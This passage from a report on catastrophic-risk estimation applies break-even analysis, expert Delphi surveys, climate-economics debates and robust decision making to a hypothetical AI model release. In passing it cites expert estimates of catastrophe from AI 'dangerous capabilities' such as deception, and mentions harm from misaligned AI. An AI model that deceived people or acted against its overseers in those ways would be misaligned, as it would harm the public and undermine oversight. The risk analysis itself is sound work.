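The release case's 0.1% likelihood falls exactly on the boundary between two likelihood bands. Its $100 billion loss belongs in the fourth harm level, "devastating", so the risk level is 5 or 6, depending on the band. But that harm level starts at $40 billion, which looks inconsistent with the rest of the scale. Four of the other five levels equate one death with $10 million, and at that rate the 40,000 deaths that mark the fourth level would correspond to $400 billion. With that floor, the release case would drop to the third level and score 4 or 5.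 Bands imply less precision than decimals, but the score of a case near a boundary still depends on where the boundary was set.

When assessors disagree, Wisakanto and colleagues have them compare their reasons, revise their estimates and then keep the highest one. This keeps a lone dissenter's high estimate from disappearing, as the 5% did from the register in the previous section. It also biases the scores upwards, so a board can't use them to calculate an expected loss.

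All these methods depend on somebody thinking of the disaster first. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Under their "dark speculation" proposal, an agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe and sends it to a separate group of underwriters, who estimate its probability and cost. The groups are separate so that the author of a vivid story doesn't also decide how likely it is. The underwriters update their estimates as real events occur. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them alongside the story, and writes another story.

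The argument that this method would work better than relying on past events comes from a mathematical model. The model assumes that nobody forgets an imagined event and that the average loss from a catastrophe is finite, though some climate economists doubt the second assumption for the most extreme risks. Even after many rounds, the total would leave out events that nobody had imagined.

### How errors multiply along a chain

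The release case has so far used 0.1% without an explanation of where it came from. The numbers here are invented, but suppose the company's staff built the 0.1% figure from four steps. For each step, they made a best guess, a low estimate of half that guess, and a high estimate of twice that guess.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones happen | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously tries to use the model for mass harm | 20% | 40% | 80% |
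| The model gives them help they could not get elsewhere | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| They turn that help into a working attack | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Nobody stops them before the harm is catastrophic | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| All four steps | 0.00625% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

An estimate within a factor of two would be impressive for any of these steps, but errors of that size compound over the whole chain, making the high figure 256 times the low one. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of $100 billion, the expected loss runs from about $6 million to $1.6 billion. Releasing the model now is clearly the best option at the low end of that range, but at the high end it is worse than never releasing it, and the safeguards are well worth their cost.

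A simulation would normally narrow that range, since all four estimates are unlikely to be too low at once. How unlikely depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose the low, best and high values are equally likely at every step. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all four steps take their high value is 1 in 81, and the mean for the chain is 0.185%. If the errors always go together, that chance is 1 in 3 and the mean is

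(0.00625% + 0.1% + 1.6%) / 3 = 0.57%

An expected loss of $570 million exceeds the $200 million threshold and goes to the board, but one of $185 million does not. The two calculations use the same estimates for every step and differ only in an assumption about correlation, which most readers of the register would never see.

For AI, errors in different inputs are more plausibly related than independent. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably good at evading detection too, yet most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. Accounting for correlations is laborious because any pair of inputs may be correlated, and five inputs form ten pairs while ten inputs form 45.

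The estimate also depends on the number of steps. Every factor is below one, so a longer list tends to produce a smaller answer. Ten steps at 50% each multiply to about 0.1%, and an assessor who forgets that success at one step makes the next more likely can make almost any disaster look remote. Leaving out alternative routes to the same harm also lowers the estimate. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that many existing methods may give only a lower bound on the risk because they omit such routes.

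### What 272 experts estimated

Asking experts for the overall probability avoids multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, but it hides how they reached their answer. Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study in which participants answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. A total of 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

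Participants rated only the risks they had expertise in, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that might occur within five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carried on as they were, and once assuming that they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

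If nothing changed, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, which include deception and weapons design. With pragmatic efforts, the average for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. Even then, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. At $10 million per death, a million deaths would equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial criterion. The researchers had raised that criterion from $10 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. An expert who added up losses over the five years could have counted fraud costing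 just over $20 billion a year as a catastrophe, and another expert who was thinking of an engineered pandemic could have given the same probability.

The 18 figures can't be added together to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the total would be at least 180%. The usual correction, which treats the risks as independent, gives 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but this is also wrong because the categories overlap. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Catastrophes may also share causes, such as a race between developers. Saeri and colleagues never asked for the chance that at least one would happen, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

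The choice of experts probably pushed the figures up. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, who tend to give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part, and only 20% of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Forecasting tournaments have produced lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they used stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from the definitions rather than the choice of respondents.

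### Checking a model before the disaster

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop named validation as one of the least developed parts of AI risk modelling. Their doubts deserve attention because the paper's lead authors helped to develop both scenario-based estimation and the Bayesian-network proposal. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, and nuclear regulators could eventually compare Rasmussen's estimate with a few actual meltdowns. AI modellers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and oversight bodies need the estimates before one occurs.

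Analysts can partly check a risk model's estimate. They can vary each input and see how much the estimate changes. If it hardly changes, an error in that input matters little, although a stable estimate can still be wrong. A better check is to test one step of the risk model by experiment. Developers already run trials in which novice hackers attempt a challenge with full access to an AI model, to measure how much it helps them. If a risk model is built on the assumption that AI doubles a novice's chance of success, novices in such a trial should succeed about twice as often with AI as without it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* suggests testing whether a risk model can predict a real incident when given only the data available beforehand.

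For these checks, analysts need to know how often attackers succeed without AI, so that they can measure what it adds. That will get harder to learn as AI becomes part of ordinary work and fewer attacks are made without it. The comparison will increasingly depend on experiments with recruited volunteers.

Workshop participants also wanted modellers to list their assumptions, with the evidence for each, and to revise the model when an assumption fails instead of waiting for an annual review. They thought an organisation that provides services to a developer should not also audit its risk model. Using language models as experts raises a similar problem of independence, since an AI system would be helping to judge how dangerous AI systems are. Even if its estimates were accurate, policymakers might not trust them.

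### Ranking risks, setting thresholds and structuring discussion

The methods are already good enough to structure a discussion. Once staff have written out the four steps in the table, a board can ask which step they know least about, what it would take to learn more, and whether they missed another route to catastrophe. The answers are useful even if nobody believes the 0.1% estimate. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about models that don't have numbers yet.

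Ranking is harder to defend, and how much harder depends on what the board wants to rank. Comparing safeguards within one model is the most promising use, because an error in the number of attackers, for example, affects every option similarly. Two models can give different totals for damage and still show the same safeguard preventing the most. Rasmussen's team likewise got its ranking of accident causes roughly right, but it had much better data.

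Rankings of whole categories of AI risk are less reliable. In the Delphi study, the five most severe risks had average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The 95% intervals for the probability of catastrophe also overlapped, at 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for the concentration of power. A risk committee could reasonably use the list to decide what to examine, but it shouldn't move money from the fourth risk to the first just because of their ranks.

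Estimates need to be most accurate when a risk is close to a threshold. In the release case, the escalation threshold corresponds to a probability of 0.2%, and the estimated range is 0.00625% to 1.6%, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the board should hear about the risk. Jackson and colleagues add that thresholds require cautious, upper-end estimates, while many current methods produce lower bounds.

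A crude estimate can be enough when it is far from the threshold. The Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities is nearly 5% a year if spread evenly, and it would exceed the UK's 2019 floor of 0.001% even if it were a thousand times too high. A national risk office therefore doesn't need to settle the dispute between the experts and the forecasters before listing the risk, provided it accepts the panel's definition of catastrophe. The company cannot use the figure for its own decision, because the panel judged AI as a whole, not the release of one model.

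No estimate can settle how much risk to tolerate. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for outcomes they consider unacceptable. Engineers who have designed every part of a system can often show that it meets such a requirement, but AI developers mostly can't, because training produces their models' inner workings and nobody can fully explain how those workings lead to behaviour.

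## What expected-loss analysis did in climate policy

Economists have spent more than thirty years estimating the expected loss from climate change, and US regulators have used the results in their decisions. Although the economists had physical models of the climate and a long temperature record, their estimates depended heavily on the tail (the rare, extreme end of the range of possible losses), where they had very little data.

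### From a tonne of carbon to a dollar figure

The social cost of carbon is the harm, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists calculate it with integrated assessment models, which join a simple model of the climate to a simple model of the world economy. The best known is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus developed in the early 1990s. An analyst starts with a forecast of emissions and uses the model to calculate the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air and the resulting warming. A formula called the damage function converts the warming into lost output. The analyst then runs the model again with one extra tonne of emissions. The difference in damage between the two runs, added up over centuries, is the harm from that tonne.

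Most of the harm comes long after the emission, and economists discount it, counting a dollar of future harm as less than a dollar today. The result depends heavily on the discount rate. A loss of $1,000 in 100 years counts as $138 today at 2% a year, $52 at 3% and about $1 at 7%.

US agencies have used dollar estimates of the harm from greenhouse gas emissions since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). A federal appeals court pushed them towards this in 2007, when it rejected new fuel-economy standards for light trucks, partly because the regulator had given cuts in carbon emissions no dollar value. The judges accepted that estimates varied widely, but held that the value was "certainly not zero".

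In 2010 a working group of federal agencies ran three models and chose a central estimate of $21 for the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide. It also published a figure of about $65, which only 5% of the model runs exceeded, to represent worse-than-expected damage. Newer versions of the same models raised the central figure to about $33 in 2013. The first Trump administration cut it to between $1 and $7, mainly by counting only damage inside the United States and by adding a 7% discount rate. The Biden administration returned to the earlier method in 2021, which gave $51 after inflation. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised the figure to $190, using newer research and a 2% discount rate.

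The figure was useful despite its instability. At $190 a tonne, a rule that prevents 10 million tonnes of emissions has a climate benefit of $1.9 billion, which officials can compare with what the rule costs industry. Without a figure, they would have had to weigh a cost in dollars against a written description of the climate benefit.

### Why agencies stopped using it

President Trump disbanded the working group again in January 2025. That May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House's regulatory office, issued a memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), telling agencies to stop putting money values on climate damage unless a statute plainly required it. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reports that the memo revoked the $190 figure. In the memo, Clark repeats the president's complaint that the calculation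 has "a poor basis in empirical science". According to Argus Media, he also justifies the change on the grounds that the uncertainties "are too great".

Clark had some reason to distrust a number that had moved between $1 and $190 in under a decade. But much of that movement came from choices about whose damage to count and how heavily to discount the future, and anyone could inspect those choices. Leaving climate damage out of the sum is also a choice, and it has the same effect as setting the figure at zero.

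In February 2026, for example, the EPA (2026) repealed all its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles and announced savings of over $1.3 trillion. It did not estimate the costs to public health and the environment, according to Harvard EELP's *EPA Repealed the Endangerment Finding and GHG Emissions Standards for Motor Vehicles* (2026). Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), which covers only cars and light trucks, estimates that the repeal will cost Americans more than $700 billion over about 25 years. As with the blank register entry, officials judged a harm too uncertain to price and left it out of the total.

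### How the tail can decide the average

A simple formula shows why uncertainty about the tail does so much damage to an expected loss. Suppose every disaster of some kind costs at least x₀, and the chance that one costs more than x is (x₀/x)ᵃ. The higher the exponent a, the faster large disasters become rare. If a is above 1, the average loss is

mean loss = a·x₀ / (a − 1)

and if a is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

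| a | Chance of a loss above 100·x₀ | Share of the mean from those losses | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2·x₀ |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 3·x₀ |
| 1.1 | about 1 in 160 | 63% | 11·x₀ |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | undefined | infinite |

At a = 1.1, nearly two thirds of the mean comes from disasters that cost over 100 times as much as the smallest. A record of 50 disasters has a 73% chance of containing none that large. Such a record would also give only a rough estimate of a. If the estimate were 1.1, the 95% range would run from about 0.8 to 1.4, and the mean could be anything from 3.5·x₀ to infinity.

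Statisticians call a tail fat when the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, uses US share prices as an example. Their largest monthly rise between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%. If price changes had followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same mean and spread, the largest rise in 150 years would have been around 16%. Pandemics, wars and earthquakes also have fat tails.

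### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate economists could not avoid this problem by assuming a thin tail. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts from a bell curve, whose extremes are extremely rare if its spread is known. Researchers have to estimate the spread of climate outcomes from a limited number of studies, so they must allow for the possibility that it is wider than their estimate, and this fattens the tail. An outcome five standard deviations above the mean has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million if the spread is known, but about 1 in 500 if the spread is estimated from five observations.

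The second ingredient is risk aversion. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more the poorer its recipient is. If the risk-aversion coefficient is 2, a standard value, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone left with 1% of it. Weitzman showed that, as disasters get larger, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than their probability falls, so the expected value of a little more future consumption is infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that society should give up almost everything it has today to protect itself, no matter how many more studies researchers do.

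Weitzman did not take the infinity literally, and removed it by setting a floor under how far consumption could fall. He linked the floor to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation ending. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the floor is 1% of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%, where an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much as it is at 1%. The answer is then finite, but it depends on a value nobody knows how to set.

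Weitzman combined 22 published studies of how far the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and added a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils. He estimated a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but objected to the usual alternative of treating small, imprecise probabilities as zero.

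The theorem matters less where people have good reason to think losses are limited. Weitzman was less worried about asteroids because astronomers know much about their orbits and how often they hit. He included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible catastrophes, and said his view that climate change was the most serious might be little more than raw intuition. By his test, AI looks closer to climate change than to asteroids, because there is no long record of the harm and no accepted limit on it.

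### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but doubted that it described climate change. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) suggested a practical test based on earthquakes. A planner who considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance a year might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. The planner then repeats the analysis with rarer and larger earthquakes. If the distance stays near 100 metres, the tail doesn't matter. If it grows and then settles, the tail matters but the analysis still works. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, there is no best policy. Nordhaus called this last case strong tail dominance and argued that nobody had shown it for climate change.

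He argued in part that the theorem relies on an implausible view of what people would pay. If losing all consumption is infinitely bad, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a hit is one in 10²⁰. Societies accept tiny risks of catastrophe when removing them would be extremely expensive. Phillips-Robins makes a similar point: extinction is the worst possible outcome, but it is implausible to treat it as infinitely bad.

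Nordhaus also looked in historical data for limits on warming and economic collapse. He inferred from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C. He collected economic data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found that the tail of the declines had an exponent between 2.3 and 4.5, depending on the sample. With an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

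The ice-core limit on warming does not limit the damage that warming does, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. Weitzman had already made this point in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), his answer to an earlier version of Nordhaus's argument. The record of economic collapses has a similar weakness, because those countries could trade with and borrow from a functioning world economy, and a global catastrophe might leave no country able to do so.

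Nordhaus's most useful objection for an oversight body is that the theorem does not compare policies. If a disaster would be equally likely and equally bad under every option, it cannot affect the choice between them, however terrible it is. In the release case, p should therefore be the extra chance of catastrophe from releasing this model, excluding the risk from AI that other companies will build anyway.

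Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed less about what to do than the word "infinite" suggests. Weitzman did not want governments to abandon cost-benefit analysis, and thought its results could still be informative if analysts looked far into the tail. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that there is no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis. His 2010 draft lists "robotic enslavement" among the unlikely events that deserve attention.

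### What the models left out

There is good evidence that the models gave catastrophe too little weight, whichever side of that argument was right. Phillips-Robins notes that some of the models behind the official US figure left out extreme outcomes entirely. Others included high warming but were based on almost no evidence about its effects. Nordhaus himself wrote in 2010 that studies of climate damage mostly covered rich countries and warming of up to 2.5°C.

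Economists therefore had to extend the damage function far beyond the data, usually by assuming that damage grows with the square of warming. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman objected that they had chosen this curve mainly because it was familiar and easy to interpret. Two invented curves, both starting from a loss of 1% of output at 2°C, show how much the choice matters.

| Warming | Loss grows with the square of warming | Loss doubles with each degree |
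|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1% | 1% |
| 3°C | 2.25% | 2% |
| 4°C | 4% | 4% |
| 6°C | 9% | 16% |
| 8°C | 16% | 64% |

No study of warming up to 4°C could realistically distinguish between these two curves, but at 8°C one implies a severe depression and the other implies the loss of most of the economy.

More research has not produced agreement on the size of climate damages. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, as finding that damage estimates differ too much in size and method to give a robust range.

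Researchers also dispute the probability of extreme warming. *Risk Management and Climate Change* (Kunreuther, Heal and colleagues, 2012) reports that estimates of the chance that doubled carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than 4.5°C ranged from less than 2% to over 50% across studies. *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2013) explains that the studies use overlapping data, so analysts cannot treat them as independent and average out their errors. Researchers also cannot test the models properly, because they cannot run controlled experiments on the whole climate.

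In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) attributes about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes the IPCC calls "extremely unlikely", with a probability of 5% or less. He points out that people routinely insure against events that unlikely, such as car crashes. His estimate comes from a model whose treatment of these outcomes is itself open to doubt, but it shows how much of the expected loss an analyst could miss by ignoring anything below 5%.

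### Circular A-4 and effects without a price

US agencies had official guidance for effects like these in Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003 on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. Under the Circular, agencies should put effects in dollars where they can, report others in physical units such as lives or tonnes, and describe in words what they cannot count. If the science is too uncertain for probabilities, an agency may present several scenarios with any evidence about which is most likely. Farber criticizes the Circular for not explaining how to build the scenarios or what to do with the results.

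Agencies seldom applied this guidance to catastrophes. When Phillips-Robins wrote in 2022, no public cost-benefit assessment of a regulation had tried to value preventing a pandemic, a bioterrorist attack or harm from misaligned AI. He proposed that agencies start by quantifying even these risks, then support the numbers with a qualitative argument, especially if the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

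OMB revised Circular A-4 in November 2023. According to ExecutiveGov, the changes covered effects without a price, discounting and whether to count effects abroad. The new version dropped the 7% discount rate and, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, set a default rate for long-term effects that fell gradually from 2.0% to 1.1%. These lower rates gave far more weight to harm in the next century. Agencies began applying the revision to proposed rules in March 2024, but OMB withdrew it in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

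### Break-even analysis

The 2003 Circular also recommends break-even analysis for important effects that an agency cannot put into numbers. The agency calculates how large the unquantified benefit would have to be to cover the rule's cost. The Department of Homeland Security has used this method for rules against terrorism because it could not estimate the odds of an attack. Suppose a border rule costs $100 million a year and an attack would cost $10 billion. The rule pays for itself if it prevents at least one attack every 100 years. Officials still have to decide whether it would, but that is easier than forecasting the number of attacks.

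The same method works for an unknown probability. Kunreuther and colleagues describe a climate version, in which analysts find the probability at which a decision-maker would switch strategies, then compare it with published estimates. Sometimes the disagreement between those estimates doesn't matter to the decision. Kunreuther and colleagues argue, for instance, that the dispute about very high warming barely affects what governments must do now to stay below 2°C, because most studies already agree that the task is hard.

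In the release case, the board needs two break-even probabilities, the values of p at which two options are equally good. With L at $100 billion, releasing now and releasing with safeguards are equally good at the 0.25% found earlier, where pL is $250 million. Not releasing is worth nothing, so it equals releasing with safeguards, worth 800 − pL/5 in millions of dollars, when

800 − pL/5 = 0, so pL = 4,000

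That makes the second probability 4%. The board should release now if it thinks p is below 0.25%, add the safeguards if p is between 0.25% and 4%, and refuse release if p is higher.

The directors no longer have to agree on p. One who believes it is 0.5% and another who believes it is 3% can both vote for the safeguards. The staff's four-step range of 0.00625% to 1.6% was too wide to give a useful expected loss, but all of it lies below 4%. If the board trusts that range, it can rule out refusing release and concentrate on whether p is above 0.25%. The expert who put p at 5% would still object, and the board could ask what that expert knows that the others don't.

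### What the break-even line depends on

The method removes the need for an exact p, but the position of each line depends on L, which is only a placeholder.

| Cost of a catastrophe (L) | Safeguards are worth buying above | Refusing release is best above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2.5% | 40% |
| $100 billion | 0.25% | 4% |
| $1 trillion | 0.025% | 0.4% |
| $10 trillion | 0.0025% | 0.04% |

The company's best guess of 0.1% points to immediate release in the first two rows, safeguards in the third and no release in the fourth. Staff who want a particular answer can get it by choosing L, just as they could with a dollar threshold. A board can protect itself by asking for the whole table and checking that p and L describe the same event. A $10 trillion catastrophe is presumably less likely than a $100 billion one, so multiplying the larger loss by the probability of the smaller would exaggerate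 the danger.

A single value of L also leaves out the tail of very large losses. Suppose $100 billion is the smallest loss that counts as a catastrophe, and larger ones follow the formula above. If a is 2, the average catastrophe costs $200 billion and both lines halve, to 0.125% and 2%. If a is 1.1, the average is $1.1 trillion and the lines fall to about 0.023% and 0.36%. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite, both lines are at zero, and the company should never release a model that carries any risk of catastrophe. Few boards would accept that, but to avoid it they would have to cap the loss, which raises Weitzman's problem of where to set the cap.

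The estimate of how well the safeguards work matters too. If they removed only two fifths of the risk instead of four fifths, they would be worth buying only once p passed 0.5%, and refusing release would become the best option at about 1.3%. If they removed just a fifth, no value of p would make buying them better than both releasing now and not releasing at all. Developers can at least test safeguards before release, so a board can reasonably demand evidence for this estimate.

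## Robust decision making: testing options across many futures

Directors do not have to agree on p to use break-even analysis, but someone must still fix L and the strength of the safeguards before the lines mean anything. Robust decision making (RDM) can leave all three open. Analysts test each option in many computed futures, find where it fails, and revise it. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, developed the method in the 1990s, after years of internal debate about combat simulations that nobody could trust to predict a war.

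Robust decision making suits problems like planning a dam in Ghana. Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues (2012), in *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, compare two climate models, one of which predicts 20% more rain there by the end of the century and the other 30% less. The average is a 5% fall, which neither model predicts, and a dam built for it could perform badly if either model is right. They recommend looking for a design that performs acceptably across the whole range.

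### The steps of an analysis

Decision-makers first set out their goals, their options, what they don't know, and how they think each option leads to results. Analysts build a computer model of how the options lead to results, run every option through it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and keep all the results. They then use statistical software to search for the conditions that best separate the futures in which an option meets its goal from those in which it misses, a step they call scenario discovery. The decision-makers use those conditions to design better options, which the analysts test the same way. The group then compares what each option costs with what it protects against, and may repeat the process.

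*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making (RDM) as running the analysis "backward". An RDM analyst starts with a plan and asks what would have to be true for it to fail, whereas a conventional analyst forecasts the future and then picks the best plan for it.

In the release case, the options are to release now (A), release with safeguards (B) or not release (C), and the unknowns are p and L. Suppose the analysts try p at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and L at $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. That makes 12 futures, and in each the expected loss from releasing now is pL.

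| | L = $10 billion | L = $100 billion | L = $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01% | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| p = 0.1% | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| p = 1% | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| p = 10% | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |

The board also needs a pass-fail test for each option. RDM analysts often use regret, the difference between what an option yields in a given future and what the best option would yield there. Suppose the board accepts regret of at most $500 million. Each future specifies the probability of a catastrophe but not whether one happens, so an option's yield here is its expected value, as in earlier sections. The next table groups futures by their value of pL, with amounts in millions of dollars.

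| pL | Number of futures | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 199 | 999 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 192 | 990 |
| 100 | 3 | 0 | 120 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9,000 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 99,000 | 19,200 | 0 |
| **Futures passed** | **12** | **6** | **9** | **3** |

Releasing now is the best option in half the futures and fails in the other half, sometimes by tens of billions of dollars. Releasing with safeguards passes in nine futures.

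### Where option B fails, and a new option

Option B fails in the three futures where pL reaches $10 billion, though the exact threshold, which falls between grid points, is $6.5 billion. This condition is more useful to the board than the count of failures, because the board can ask whether anyone has a good reason to think the expected loss could be that large. The expert from the earlier panel who put p at 5% would say yes if a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, but no if it would cost $100 billion.

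A real model may have dozens of inputs and no such simple line, so the software usually looks for ranges of two or three inputs. Here it might return "p of at least 1% and L of at least $100 billion". B fails in three of the four futures that rule covers. Analysts accept a few such errors to get a description that a committee can remember.

The safeguards leave a fifth of the risk in place, which is still too much when the risk is very large. The company could add option D, which is to release with safeguards and commit in advance to halt the service if precursors appear. Precursors are events that do little harm but show that a path to serious harm exists, such as a user getting most of the way to a working weapon before a filter blocks them. Suppose that monitoring and false alarms cut the gain to $700 million, and that the halt cuts the chance of catastrophe to p/50. D is then the best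 option in some futures, so the regret for every option needs to be recalculated.

| pL | Number of futures | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C | Regret of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 199 | 999 | 299 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 192 | 990 | 290 |
| 100 | 3 | 0 | 120 | 900 | 202 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 680 | 80 | 680 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9,500 | 1,700 | 500 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 99,000 | 19,200 | 0 | 1,300 |
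| **Futures passed** | **12** | **6** | **9** | **3** | **11** |

Option D passes in 11 futures, and the other counts stay the same. It fails only when p is 10% and L is $1 trillion, because a fiftieth of that risk is still an expected loss of $2 billion.

The p/50 figure is generous because it assumes the halt would prevent nine in ten of the catastrophes that the safeguards miss. But D would still pass in 11 futures if the halt prevented only two in five. If the halt never worked, D would pass in nine, like B, and earn $100 million less than B in each. So the board needs reasonable confidence, rather than a precise estimate, that warning signs would appear and staff would act on them in time in at least two cases out of five.

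If the risk turns out to be negligible, however, option D earns about $300 million less than option A, releasing now. At the company's best guess, with p at 0.1% and L at $100 billion, D yields $698 million and A yields $900 million, so a board that trusted that guess would still choose A. In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) define robustness as accepting a small drop in expected performance in exchange for a large improvement in the worst cases. They adapted DICE, Nordhaus's climate-economy model, to include an abrupt climate threshold, and found that the more robust strategies spent more on cutting emissions in the near term. In the release case, choosing D over A would give up more than a fifth of A's expected value, and the directors would have to decide whether that drop is small.

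### Hidden probabilities and the pass mark

Counting futures gives all 12 equal weight, which nobody at the company believes they deserve. The average p across the table is 2.8%, 28 times the company's best guess. If a sceptical manager added a row with p at 0.001%, Option A would pass in all three new futures, and its score would rise from 6 out of 12 to 9 out of 15 even though nobody had learned anything about the model.

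This is a version of an objection philosophers have raised, that RDM relies on probabilities without stating them. Analysts are judging likelihood when they decide that a 10% chance of catastrophe is plausible enough to simulate but a 60% chance isn't. The best reply is to report the conditions for failure alongside the count. Option D misses the $500 million mark only where pL is above $60 billion, however many futures the table includes. Directors can then apply their own probabilities to those conditions. Analysts can also repeat the comparison with several sets of probabilities and show which ones favour each option.

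A board might try to avoid weighting by choosing the option with the smallest worst regret. In the last table that is C, with a worst regret of $999 million against $1.3 billion for D. The board would then refuse to release the model because of one extreme future out of 12. If the analysts had capped p at 8%, D's worst regret would have been $900 million and the same rule would have picked D.

Britain's electricity grid operator has used this rule, under the name "least worst regret", to choose network investments. Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, a review that the operator commissioned, found that the results often depend "in a non-intuitive way" on which energy scenarios the analysts choose. They also thought the rule could be too cautious because it ignores that some scenarios are likelier than others. *Decision making for future energy systems* (2020), a report for the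 energy regulator Ofgem, had already discussed concerns about the rule. Palmer and colleagues recommend robust Bayesian analysis instead, in which analysts give each scenario a probability, vary those probabilities, and look for an option that stays best or close to best throughout. Option D also does well on that test. With L at $100 billion, it falls at most $300 million short of the best option for any p up to 50%.

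Philosophers have also asked why a decision-maker should settle for "good enough" when they could look for the best option and still take robustness into account. In the release case, a simple count of passes doesn't show how far each option misses the mark when it fails. If the board lowers its pass mark from $500 million to $250 million, B still passes in nine futures but D passes in only eight, so B comes out ahead. Yet D misses the new mark by less than $50 million in three of its four failures, while B misses it by at least $1.4 billion every time it fails.

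One defence of settling for a good-enough option comes from voting theory, where counting approvals is a respectable way to choose if nobody can compare how strongly voters feel. Another is practical. When p could be off by a factor of ten, the "best" option is best only for a number nobody trusts, whereas a company may know quite well how large a loss it could absorb. A pass mark based on such a limit is easier to defend than one chosen because it is a round number. In either case, the board should see how far an option falls short each time it misses the mark.

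### What water agencies did with it

RDM led the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, to change its plan. In 2005 the agency planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but did not consider climate change. Two years later, RAND helped it test the plan in 200 simulated futures. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. According to Lempert and colleagues, the plan failed in about 120 of the futures.

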